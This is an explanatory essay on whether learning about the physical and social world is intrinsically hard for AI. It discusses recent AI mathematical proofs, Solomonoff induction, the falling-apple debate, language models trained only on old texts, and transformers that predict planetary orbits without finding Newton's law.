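# Is Learning About the Physical and Social World Intrinsically Hard for AI?

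## What the question asks and the ways in which learning can be hard

Empirical learning means finding out how the world is from observation, experiment or practice, while deduction means working out what follows from accepted premises. AI systems have recently become very good at deduction in mathematics. It is much less clear whether they will become as good at learning about matter, living things and people, or whether such learning is hard for every learner, however intelligent. The answer bears on how soon AI could understand the world better than people do.

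Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how far the deductive side has come. In October, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every spatial dimension. The mathematician Christopher Sogge posed it in 1991. It concerns waves, which can focus sharply but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is far milder than at the worst one. The conjecture was the strongest in a chain of conjectures, each of which implies the next, as Quanta Magazine explained in *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (2023), so the proof settled several of them at once. OpenAI had the argument on 18 October and a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the next day, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*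 (2026).

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November and OpenAI released one later the same day, both with Lean versions. The conjecture dates from the late 1970s and compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. With 13 rows, each written-out sum has more than six billion terms, as NDTV noted in *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians have long had shortcuts for the determinant, but Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications. The number of operations must grow at least as fast as $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some positive constant *c*, where *n* is the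 number of rows, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow set out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Any fixed power $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually overtakes any constant multiple of $\log n$, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

A formal proof breaks each line of argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify them mechanically, which lets AI models check their own work, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explained in November 2026. A model can propose a step, have it checked within moments, and try again, without needing any information from outside the computer. A conjecture about a drug or a housing market has no such checker, so someone has to test it by observation.

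In 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that the world "remains much the same", even though AI had by then disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and he was willing to say that superintelligence had arrived. People still drove to work and sat in front of screens, productivity growth was decent but not amazing, and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than it had ten years before. This is weak evidence of a limit on learning, since new technologies usually take time to spread, but it does raise the question of what, if anything, keeps a very capable reasoner from changing the world.

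### What a learner does

A learner, whether a person or a program, has some data, a set of candidate hypotheses and a way of choosing among them. For example, a man who wonders whether cheese gives him headaches might use a diary as his data. If cheese is to blame, he expects a headache after four in five cheese meals; if not, he expects one after one in five. He eats cheese three times and gets a headache each time. Each headache is four times as probable if cheese is to blame, so the three together multiply the odds that cheese is to blame by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

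The man's conclusion depends on his prior, which is the probability a learner gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. If his prior for the cheese hypothesis was 10 per cent, the three headaches should raise the probability to about 88 per cent. If it was one in a thousand, they should raise it only to about 6 per cent. A neural network seldom has explicit priors, but its design and training make it more likely to settle on some patterns than on others, and this tendency acts as a prior.

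People have also found better ways to get data. *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?* (DeLong, 2025) quotes an earlier essay in which Smith names two great inventions of this kind: history, meaning knowledge that people record in language so that it outlives its discoverer, and science, with its controlled experiments. An AI system that has read the whole written record benefits from history, but a person or machine still has to run the experiments that science requires.

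### Six difficulties

Learning can fail, or drag, for quite different reasons, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

Sometimes the data do not contain the answer. A cake tastes the same whether the baker used brown eggs or white ones, so eating more slices doesn't change the odds of either. A cleverer taster would do no better, though eggshells in the kitchen bin might settle the question. People disagree about how much of the world is like this. The next section discusses a well-known thought experiment about a falling apple, which is meant to show that a powerful mind could manage with very little data.

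In other cases the answer can be learned, but only from too many examples. Suppose the man with the headaches eats thirty different foods and knows that exactly one of them causes his headaches, and does so every time he eats it. He can find it in five days, because there are 32 possible patterns of eating or skipping a food over that time. He gives each food a different pattern and sees which one matches his headaches. Now suppose instead that his headaches may depend on the combination of foods in any way. There are over a billion possible menus, and he can't learn anything about one from the result of another, so he would have to try them all. At one menu a day, that would take nearly three million years. The second problem takes so much longer because he could rule out far less before he started.

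A third obstacle is computation. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, a case that Eurasia Review retold in *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* Researchers did not prove that no shorter trip existed until May 2004, and the full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. They needed no more data, because they had all the distances from the start. A learner can face the same problem when its data single out one hypothesis but finding it means searching through an impractical number of rivals.

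Experiments also take time. A gardener who wants to know whether harder pruning brings more apples has to wait until autumn, and if each trial depends on the result of the last, ten trials take ten years. Thinking faster between harvests hardly shortens this, because the harvest is a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Laboratory science has bottlenecks too. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program*, in R&D World, relates Google's account of its Co-Scientist system, which took two days to return a top-ranked hypothesis matching a mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. The comparison slightly overstates the system's advantage, because the two days produced a candidate, while the team's years went into establishing that it was true. The same article describes Robin, an agent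 system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, which proposed a glaucoma drug as a treatment for an eye disease, while human researchers ran the bench experiments. Self-driving laboratories, where robots do most of the work, may remove some of this delay.

In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error about the future. Smith points out that this happens even if the present completely determines the future. For example, two paper boats put into a stream side by side may stay together for a while, then finish on opposite banks after one catches an eddy. Better instruments make longer forecasts possible, but each equal extension usually requires multiplying the precision by the same factor again.

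Finally, some knowledge arises only through practice or exchange. A recipe can describe how dough should feel, but bakers learn it with their hands, and the price a house will fetch does not exist until people bid for it. This differs from the egg example, where the fact was already settled but out of view. Smith's industrial example is the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Smith says nobody at Zeiss could write down how the firm does it. Each employee has a different set of small tricks, including some they don't notice themselves using.

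### Three meanings of "hard"

A subject may be called hard to learn because it is hard for any learner, because it is hard for current AI, or because institutions or equipment make learning it slow. Only the first kind of difficulty is intrinsic. Each kind requires different evidence, and it is easy to present evidence of one as evidence of another.

Showing that something is hard for any learner requires an argument about the problem itself, for example that the data fit two hypotheses equally well or that every possible method needs a billion examples. Some writers suspect that limits of this kind are common and that people are already close to them. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks of intelligence as a rate of conversion with an upper bound, so that improving it is more like making a ball rounder than building a tower higher. The computer scientists Arvind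 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also quoted there, argue that in many areas, such as forecasting elections, much of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that no learner could remove it with the same inputs. These are conjectures about where the bound lies, and it is much easier to establish that some bound exists than that people have nearly reached it.

Failures of current AI systems are evidence only about those systems, and that evidence can go out of date quickly. Quanta Magazine traces one example, the translation of ordinary mathematical arguments into formal ones. In May 2026 Meta published what it presented as formal versions of 26 textbooks, but they were full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in some 13 million lines of code. By 9 November the company could do the same job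 in 30 hours. The errors in May were therefore not evidence of a lasting limit on machines. However, formalization always had a checker to learn from, so rapid progress there is poor evidence that AI will improve as fast in subjects without one. AI has done less well at research that has to satisfy human judges. R&D World describes a test in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of resources to write papers on questions from two unpublished machine-learning submissions. The original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, and the faults they listed included poor judgment about what is worth publishing. Such research was plainly hard for the agents tested, but the result doesn't suggest that it is hard for every possible agent.

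Learning can also be slow because of institutions or equipment. Ruxandra Teslo, another writer whom Smith quotes, blames governance and other "frictions" for the modest economic effect of AI so far. Such delays are real but not intrinsic, since a legislature can shorten an approval process and a company can buy more microscopes. The gardener faces both kinds of delay. With enough money and land, he could try a hundred prunings on a hundred trees at once, but he would still have to wait for autumn. Smith's observation that the streets haven't changed fits any of the three meanings, so it isn't enough to show which one applies.

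### What it would mean to surpass human understanding

"Understanding" is also ambiguous. An AI system might surpass people by predicting better, explaining better, or being better able to bring things about, and even humans can have one of these abilities without another. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot move it. The staff at Zeiss can produce a mirror that none of them can fully explain.

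Smith suggests that AI may widen the gap between explanation and control. Linguists spent decades looking for simple principles behind human communication and found few. Language models then learned to write like people without anyone discovering the principles. Smith calls such regularities "cloud laws", meaning patterns that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse for one person to grasp or pass on. If much of biology or economics follows such laws, AI could far exceed people at prediction and control while adding little to what anyone can explain. Whether that would count as surpassing human understanding depends on what the understanding is for. A patient may be content with a cure that works, but a scientist who has to guess what will happen in untested conditions would rather have the explanation. The same question now arises in mathematics. The startup Axiom Math has formalized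 the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that, according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood. The proof's correctness is now certain, but a reader who wants to know *why* the theorem is true must still work through those pages.

Under any of these meanings, a limit that applies equally to humans does not keep AI below them. If nobody can predict where a paper boat will be in ten minutes, people have no advantage over AI in predicting it. How far AI could surpass people depends on how far people now are from the limit. That gap turned out to be large in chess, but Smith suspects it may be close to nothing in choosing where to have lunch. He suspects that the mathematician Terence Tao, who is superhuman when he talks about mathematics, would sound like any fairly smart man when talking about lunch.

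Even an AI that only matched a person would differ in one important way, because its owners could run more copies of it by building more data centres, while the number of human minds is limited by the birth rate. Some people hope, and others fear, that many copies working on AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating on roughly the same stock of chips. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls it "almost the default story of AI progress" that general superintelligence follows soon after AI research is automated. Clifford Sosin, in a passage that Noahpinion reproduces, gives the main reason for doubt. He argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster and better, but "it doesn't produce new facts". How much that matters depends on how much can be worked out from the facts we already have.

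## How much can be inferred from a few observations

The thought experiment about the falling apple comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. He claimed that a superintelligence looking through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of the apple's fall. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which masses curve space and time and a falling apple follows the straightest path it can through the curvature. It replaced Newton's theory that masses pull on one another across space. Yudkowsky thought the machine would be actively considering general relativity, though it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He also thought a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

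The claim comes near the end of a story about human scientists whose average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, with one star becoming brighter or dimmer each second. After about seven weeks, the flickers amount to 4,194,304 bits (each the answer to one yes-or-no question), which form a picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. By then physicists have worked out that the first shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see. Much later they realise that some not very intelligent aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. The story can't establish this, since its author decides which theories turn out to be right. The claim rests instead on a mathematical account of ideal learning.

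### The ideal learner

Yudkowsky states that even an ideal learner cannot expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore narrow a million equally likely hypotheses down to about one. A single webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains more than seven million bits before compression. According to a reader's comment on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 reply by a computational physicist writing as titotal, Yudkowsky estimated that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down.

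However, most of the seven million bits have nothing to do with gravity, and many repeat their neighbours. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on is little better than a Game Boy's. Later frames also add less than early ones. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly could show that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third could show that it is speeding up, but the twenty-first adds very little.

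In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal learner could set its priors. In Solomonoff induction, every hypothesis is a computer program that outputs predictions. Its prior is about $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes those predictions. This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Shorter programs therefore get much higher priors, which gives a precise form to Ockham's razor, the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

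The learner then applies Bayes' rule, as the man with the headaches did when he multiplied his odds by 64. If program *A* is *k* bits longer than program *B*, and *D* stands for the data, the rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=2^{-k}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

So *A* becomes as probable as *B* only when the data are $2^k$ times more likely under *A* than under *B*. That is about a thousand times for ten extra bits and about a million times for twenty. But the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so twenty observations, each twice as likely under *A*, are enough to make up for twenty extra bits.

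No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. It would have to run every possible program, including those that never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A real machine can only search some of the programs for a limited time, and a later section discusses the effect of these limits. The results also depend on the programming language, because switching languages can change a program's length by as much as the length of a translator between the two. This fixed difference stops mattering with enough data, but after three frames it could easily decide which theory ranks first.

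The theory supports Yudkowsky's claim in a weak sense. Solomonoff's learner gives every computable hypothesis some probability before it sees the first frame, and one of those hypotheses is a version of general relativity. Whether that counts as active consideration depends on *k*. If Einstein's theory needs twenty more bits than Newton's, it starts about a million times less likely. A person would disregard a hypothesis that unlikely, but a machine that could keep a billion hypotheses in mind might not. However, this defence depends on almost nothing in the frames of the apple. titotal remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations without having deduced them, and that what matters is whether the machine could use what it learned from the frames.

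### Telling Einstein from Newton with a webcam

The apple contributes so little because the two theories agree almost perfectly near the Earth. Einstein's corrections to Newton are of order $GM/(rc^2)$, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Earth's mass, *r* is the distance to its centre and *c* is the speed of light:

$$\frac{GM}{rc^2}\approx\frac{(6.67\times10^{-11})\,(5.97\times10^{24})}{(6.37\times10^{6})\,(3.00\times10^{8})^2}\approx 7\times10^{-10},$$

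or about 7 parts in 10 billion. Suppose that one frame gives the distance fallen to one part in a thousand, and that random errors average out as one over the square root of the number of measurements, *n*. The error then shrinks to the size of the correction when

$$\frac{10^{-3}}{\sqrt n}=7\times10^{-10},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx2\times10^{12}.$$

Recording two trillion frames at 30 a second would take more than 2,000 years of uninterrupted falling, and the effect would still be no larger than the error. Particle physicists usually want an effect to be five times as large as the error before they announce a discovery. That would take 25 times as long, or more than 50,000 years.

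If the errors follow a bell curve, then by Bayes' rule *n* measurements shift the odds towards the true theory by an average of $n\delta^2/(2\sigma^2\ln 2)$ bits, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two predictions and $\sigma$ is the error of a single measurement. With the same numbers as before, one bit takes nearly three trillion frames, so three frames provide about a trillionth of a bit. If Einstein's program is twenty bits longer than Newton's, the machine needs almost 60 trillion frames to make up the difference.

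Even this estimate makes the task look easier for the webcam than it is. A correction of 7 parts in 10 billion mostly changes the strength of gravity by a fixed factor, which a machine cannot detect if it learns the strength of gravity from the fall itself. To use that factor, the machine would have to know the Earth's mass and radius extremely well from some other source. Otherwise it has to look for differences in how the acceleration changes during the fall, which are only about one part in $10^{16}$ over one metre. By contrast, gravity in Newton's theory weakens with height by about 3 parts in 10 million over a metre. The table compares the three tasks, using the same rough method.

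| What the machine looks for in a one-metre fall | Size relative to gravity | Frames needed | Time at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newtonian weakening of gravity with height | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 10 million | 4 days |
| Einstein's correction, with the Earth's mass and radius known from elsewhere | $7\times10^{-10}$ | 2 trillion | over 2,000 years |
| Einstein's correction, from the fall alone | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{17}$ years |

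Averaging reduces only random errors, so a longer video would not correct for a steady draught. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is 2 per cent of the weight of a 100-gram apple and some 30 million times Einstein's correction.

An experimenter can improve the measurements and control the conditions, which works better than watching for longer. Making each measurement ten times as precise cuts the number needed by a factor of a hundred, and a box around the apple keeps out the wind. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, which is far too weak to see in falling apples. As titotal recounts, he needed 160-kilogram balls, a delicate balance that twisted in response to tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep the air still. Such an experiment has to be set up deliberately, so no amount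 of ordinary video would contain its result.

### What the rest of the picture adds

titotal doubts that a few frames would lead a machine even as far as Newton. Part of the argument concerns a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made, since titotal takes him to mean that the machine would think Newton's theory highly probable, and Einstein's fairly probable after one frame of apple and one of grass. But the main objection applies to the weaker claim too: a great many theories fit the frames. The ground might exert the same force on everything, or objects might simply accelerate until something stops them. Newton's theory even looks poor by comparison. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly approach each other, and to explain their fall by an attraction between masses, the machine must suppose that an unseen body some $10^{25}$ times as heavy as an apple lies out of shot.

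Another of titotal's alternatives is that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship, which partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts how Einstein imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift in space and concluded that acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable from the inside. A machine that noticed that its frames fitted both a planet and a spaceship would have had one of Einstein's starting ideas, but no evidence that the idea was worth pursuing.

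There is also a dispute about which theory is simpler. titotal argues that Newton's formula needs far fewer symbols than Einstein's and that, for an apple in a room, a constant downward acceleration is simpler than either. Some readers replied that Einstein's equations are short as well:

$$R_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac12 R\,g_{\mu\nu}+\Lambda g_{\mu\nu}=\kappa T_{\mu\nu}.$$

Roughly, the left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in them. Each symbol stands for a lot of mathematics, but Newton's formula assumes flat space, and a fair count would have to include a definition of that too. The same readers objected that titotal was judging the theories partly by how easy they are to simulate, whereas Solomonoff's prior depends only on a program's length, not its running time. This is correct, but the program has to output predictions, so its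 length includes the code that solves the equations, which probably favours Newton. Nobody in the discussion counted the bits, so *k* remains unknown.

A better reply is that the machine has to explain the whole picture, not just the fall. It has to account for the shadow, the shine on the skin and the existence of apples and grass. Newtonian mechanics alone would not produce the chemistry that holds an apple together. One short set of laws that produces light, chemistry and gravity might be a simpler explanation of the whole picture than separate rules for each, even though a simpler rule would do for the fall. Light could also lead to relativity, because Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism give light a fixed speed, and Einstein built special relativity on that fact before he extended it to gravity. titotal grants that general relativity may be the simplest theory for someone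 who already knows what Einstein knew, but denies that three frames could supply that knowledge. For instance, a webcam records only three brightness values at each point, through red, green and blue filters, and nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers. Both sides agreed that a spectrograph would make the problem much easier.

A program that begins with the laws of physics must also specify that there is a planet of a certain size, with apples on it and a camera pointing at one of them. One reader argued that these details take far more bits than the laws, so a learner with little data might do better with cruder rules that describe the image directly. Another guessed that the details would fit into about a megabyte and that a gigabyte of video might be enough to find the laws. That is a far more modest claim than the one about three frames, which one of titotal's most persistent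 critics declined to defend.

titotal then revealed that the two example pictures in the essay, of an apple and of some grass, were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that inferred general relativity from those pictures would have been right about our universe, but only by luck.

### How much data Einstein had

Einstein was confident of general relativity before anyone had confirmed its new predictions, which can look like evidence for Yudkowsky, but the theory had already explained a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The orbit slowly rotates, and astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that Einstein's theory gave this number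 without any adjustment. The theory also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun should bend by twice the Newtonian estimate, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919. The article gives more credit to a prediction made in advance than to an explanation of a known fact. In Solomonoff's scheme, it makes no difference whether the theory or the observation came first, because adjusting a theory to fit the data makes it longer, and the extra length already counts against it.

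In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) draws a different lesson from the same history. He argues that general relativity cannot have come from compressing data, because almost no available data required it. He thinks a machine that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit with a hidden planet, as astronomers did when they proposed Vulcan. He concludes that a language model could derive consequences from Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of the leap that produced them.

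The example of Vulcan doesn't show this. Newton's theory plus Vulcan has to specify the planet's mass and orbit. If that takes three numbers of ten bits each, the description grows by 30 bits, which lowers the theory's prior odds by a factor of about a billion. General relativity needs no such numbers, so a learner that looked for the shortest description could prefer general relativity if its basic theory is less than 30 bits longer than Newton's. Zahavy's argument is stronger about search, because a learner can't prefer a theory it never generates.

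Einstein also had much more information than an AI with only a webcam would. The theories he was trying to reconcile, Newton's and Maxwell's, summarised centuries of experiments. His success suggests that a learner who already has many observations can learn a lot from a few new ones. This is more encouraging for AI than the apple example, because modern language models are trained on descriptions of those experiments too. But it is hard to test with these models, because their training data also includes descriptions of Einstein's work.

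### Models trained only on old texts

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested getting round this by training a language model only on material from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on several attempts to build similar models.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of text from before 1900. He then trained it on physics texts, and after that on conversations so that it could answer questions. For some versions he added reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape the answers, on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, lists three: the photoelectric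 effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal; the spectrum of light from hot bodies; and radioactive decay. He gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift to see whether it could reach general relativity.

The model mostly failed. Given the photoelectric effect, it once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. According to 张, it usually imitated the style of old physics books without understanding how the observations were related. The version with the three observations scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test. He took that version from the point in training where its score was highest, which makes the model look a little better than it is.

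Some of the training texts also contained later knowledge. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version, mentions that the standard model's data included some text from after 1900. The model on which Hla built his physics experiments, described in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, was trained on extra physics texts from as late as 1905. Max Planck had introduced quanta of energy in 1900, and Hla says in *GPT-1905* that a sister model with a 1905 cutoff contains knowledge of Planck's early work. The remark about separate pulses may therefore draw on that work, which makes it weaker evidence of an independent discovery.

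In April, *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It cannot be used for Hassabis's test, because by 1931 general relativity was fifteen years old and quantum mechanics was well established. The developers hope instead to see whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Turing's theoretical computer of 1936 or the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942.

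The developers of talkie did try a simpler test of learning from a few examples. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text some short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and had them write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though larger ones did slightly better than small ones. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The developers think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but a one-character change is weak evidence for that.

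For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues built a twin of talkie with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained it on modern web text. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut its lead by about half. The two did similarly on basic language and numerical tasks. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from poor scans. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages got only 30 per cent as much out of a given amount of computation as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. If talkie does badly at something, the quality of its training text may be part of the reason.

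Leakage affects talkie too. It has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. The Decoder's report on talkie explains that a book from 1925 may carry a preface from 1960, or a library catalogue may give the wrong date. But when someone asked talkie directly whether a second world war was coming, it answered no. A model may thus contain a later fact and fail to produce it when asked, which makes leakage hard to rule out. The developers also used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's replies when training it for conversation, and they admit that this shaped its behaviour. After that training, an earlier version replied in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

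Later work has concentrated on measuring the leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (June 2026) tested several historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, measuring how improbable each model found a description of an event and also asking the models questions about the events. Descriptions became harder for the models to predict around their cutoff dates and remained so afterwards, as one would expect if the cutoffs mostly worked. A modern model helped to choose the events and score the answers, so the test favours events that modern models know about. *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026) warns that instructing a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably work, so there is no easy way to avoid training historical models from scratch.

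These failures are weak evidence of what a larger model could do. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, talkie used nearly 50 times as much computation as Hla's basic model, and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, used about 16 times as much as talkie. A modern model as small as Hla's would probably not produce original physics either, whatever texts it was trained on. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026. A clean success by a small model would be much more informative than these failures, because it would show that the old texts contained enough information for even a weak learner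 to succeed.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, and the system would get a carefully prepared collection of everything known up to that point. Besides enforcing the cutoff date, the committee would have to avoid giving hints in its questions. Hla asked his model about the photoelectric effect because he already knew that it mattered, whereas a physicist in 1900 had many other puzzles to choose from. If there were a thousand equally promising puzzles, pointing to the right one would reveal about ten bits of information.

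## Predicting a system without finding its laws

A learner can have all the information it needs to find a law and still miss it, because it can often predict well without one. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Anyone who fits the right ellipse to a planet's past positions can work out where it will be years later, with no idea of what moves it. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and the planet,

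$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them.

For a single planet the two methods give the same forecast, but their forecasts differ when something new happens. If a spacecraft fires its engine, Newton's laws give the new path, because the thrust is one more force to add, while the old ellipse no longer applies. Newton's laws also hold in situations unlike the ones that suggested them. In 1846 astronomers used them to find Neptune, by working out what unseen planet would explain the irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A fitted curve might also hold in new situations, but there is no particular reason to expect it to. Forecasts are valuable on their own, as AI weather models show, but someone who wants to change a system needs to know how it would respond.

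Kepler's results already contained the information Newton needed to work out how gravity weakens with distance. A planet on a circular orbit of radius *r* and period *T* accelerates towards the Sun at $4\pi^2r/T^2$. Kepler had found that $T^2$ is proportional to $r^3$, so the acceleration must be proportional to $1/r^2$. If an AI model learns to predict orbits but not how gravity weakens with distance, it has failed to extract information that the orbits contain.

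### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts planets' orbits, as Kepler did, had also found the law of gravity that explains them, as Newton did. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with 109 million parameters on these records, which came to 20 billion tokens. It learned to predict the next position much as a language model learns to predict the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (an $R^2$ above 0.9999). A high score is easier to get because distant planets hardly move in a week, but the network also clearly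 beat the rule that every planet stays where it is.

The researchers devised the inductive-bias probe to find out what else the network had learned. A network's inductive bias is the set of built-in tendencies that act as its prior. A physicist who knows Newton's laws uses them to draw conclusions from a few new measurements, and a network that has learned those laws should do the same.

The probe starts from a candidate description of the system's state, here the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each, each with a different simple function of the state to predict. They then fine-tuned, or trained a little further, a fresh copy of the network on each set and had all the copies make predictions for the same new orbits. If the network generalises from the state, each copy should give similar predictions for two orbits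 in nearly the same state. The copies often didn't, and they often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states. The researchers compared these results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly.

The team also fine-tuned the network to predict forces. Given the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit the network's predicted forces. For one sample the search returned $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. Four other samples gave four different wrong formulas, while the oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time. The network probably doesn't compute anything like a double cosine, because the search returns such formulas when no sensible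 law fits.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so no learner could work out the force on a planet from its path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in the force test by including two true force values from each test system in the training data, so the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but its predictions implied $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is still wrong.

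Their results on the board game Othello suggest an explanation. They trained several networks on the moves of 20 million games, and each network's top prediction for the next move was legal about 90 per cent of the time. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the pieces were often in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Training on next moves does little to make a network distinguish between two boards that allow the same moves. Similarly, representing forces doesn't improve a network's predictions of orbits if some other calculation gives the next position just as well.

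### Changing the network's assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for that other calculation, and for changes that would make a transformer use forces instead. They first examined how the earlier network received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. The best linear formula for recovering the coordinates from the codes had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can't measure distances well enough to compute $1/r^2$.

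The bins also hide most of the effect of gravity. Newton's laws allow a forecast from just two positions, a short time $\Delta t$ apart:

$$\vec r_{\text{next}}\approx 2\vec r_{\text{now}}-\vec r_{\text{previous}}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_{\text{now}}}{r^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one adds the pull of a star of mass *M*. For the Earth, with one-week steps, the last term is about 2.2 million kilometres, close to the bin width of about 2.1 million. At Jupiter's distance it is less than a twentieth of a bin. Six-month steps don't help, because the Earth goes halfway round the Sun in that time and the formula is no longer accurate. Fitting a curve to a long record averages out the rounding, so Kepler's method was the sensible one to learn from these data.

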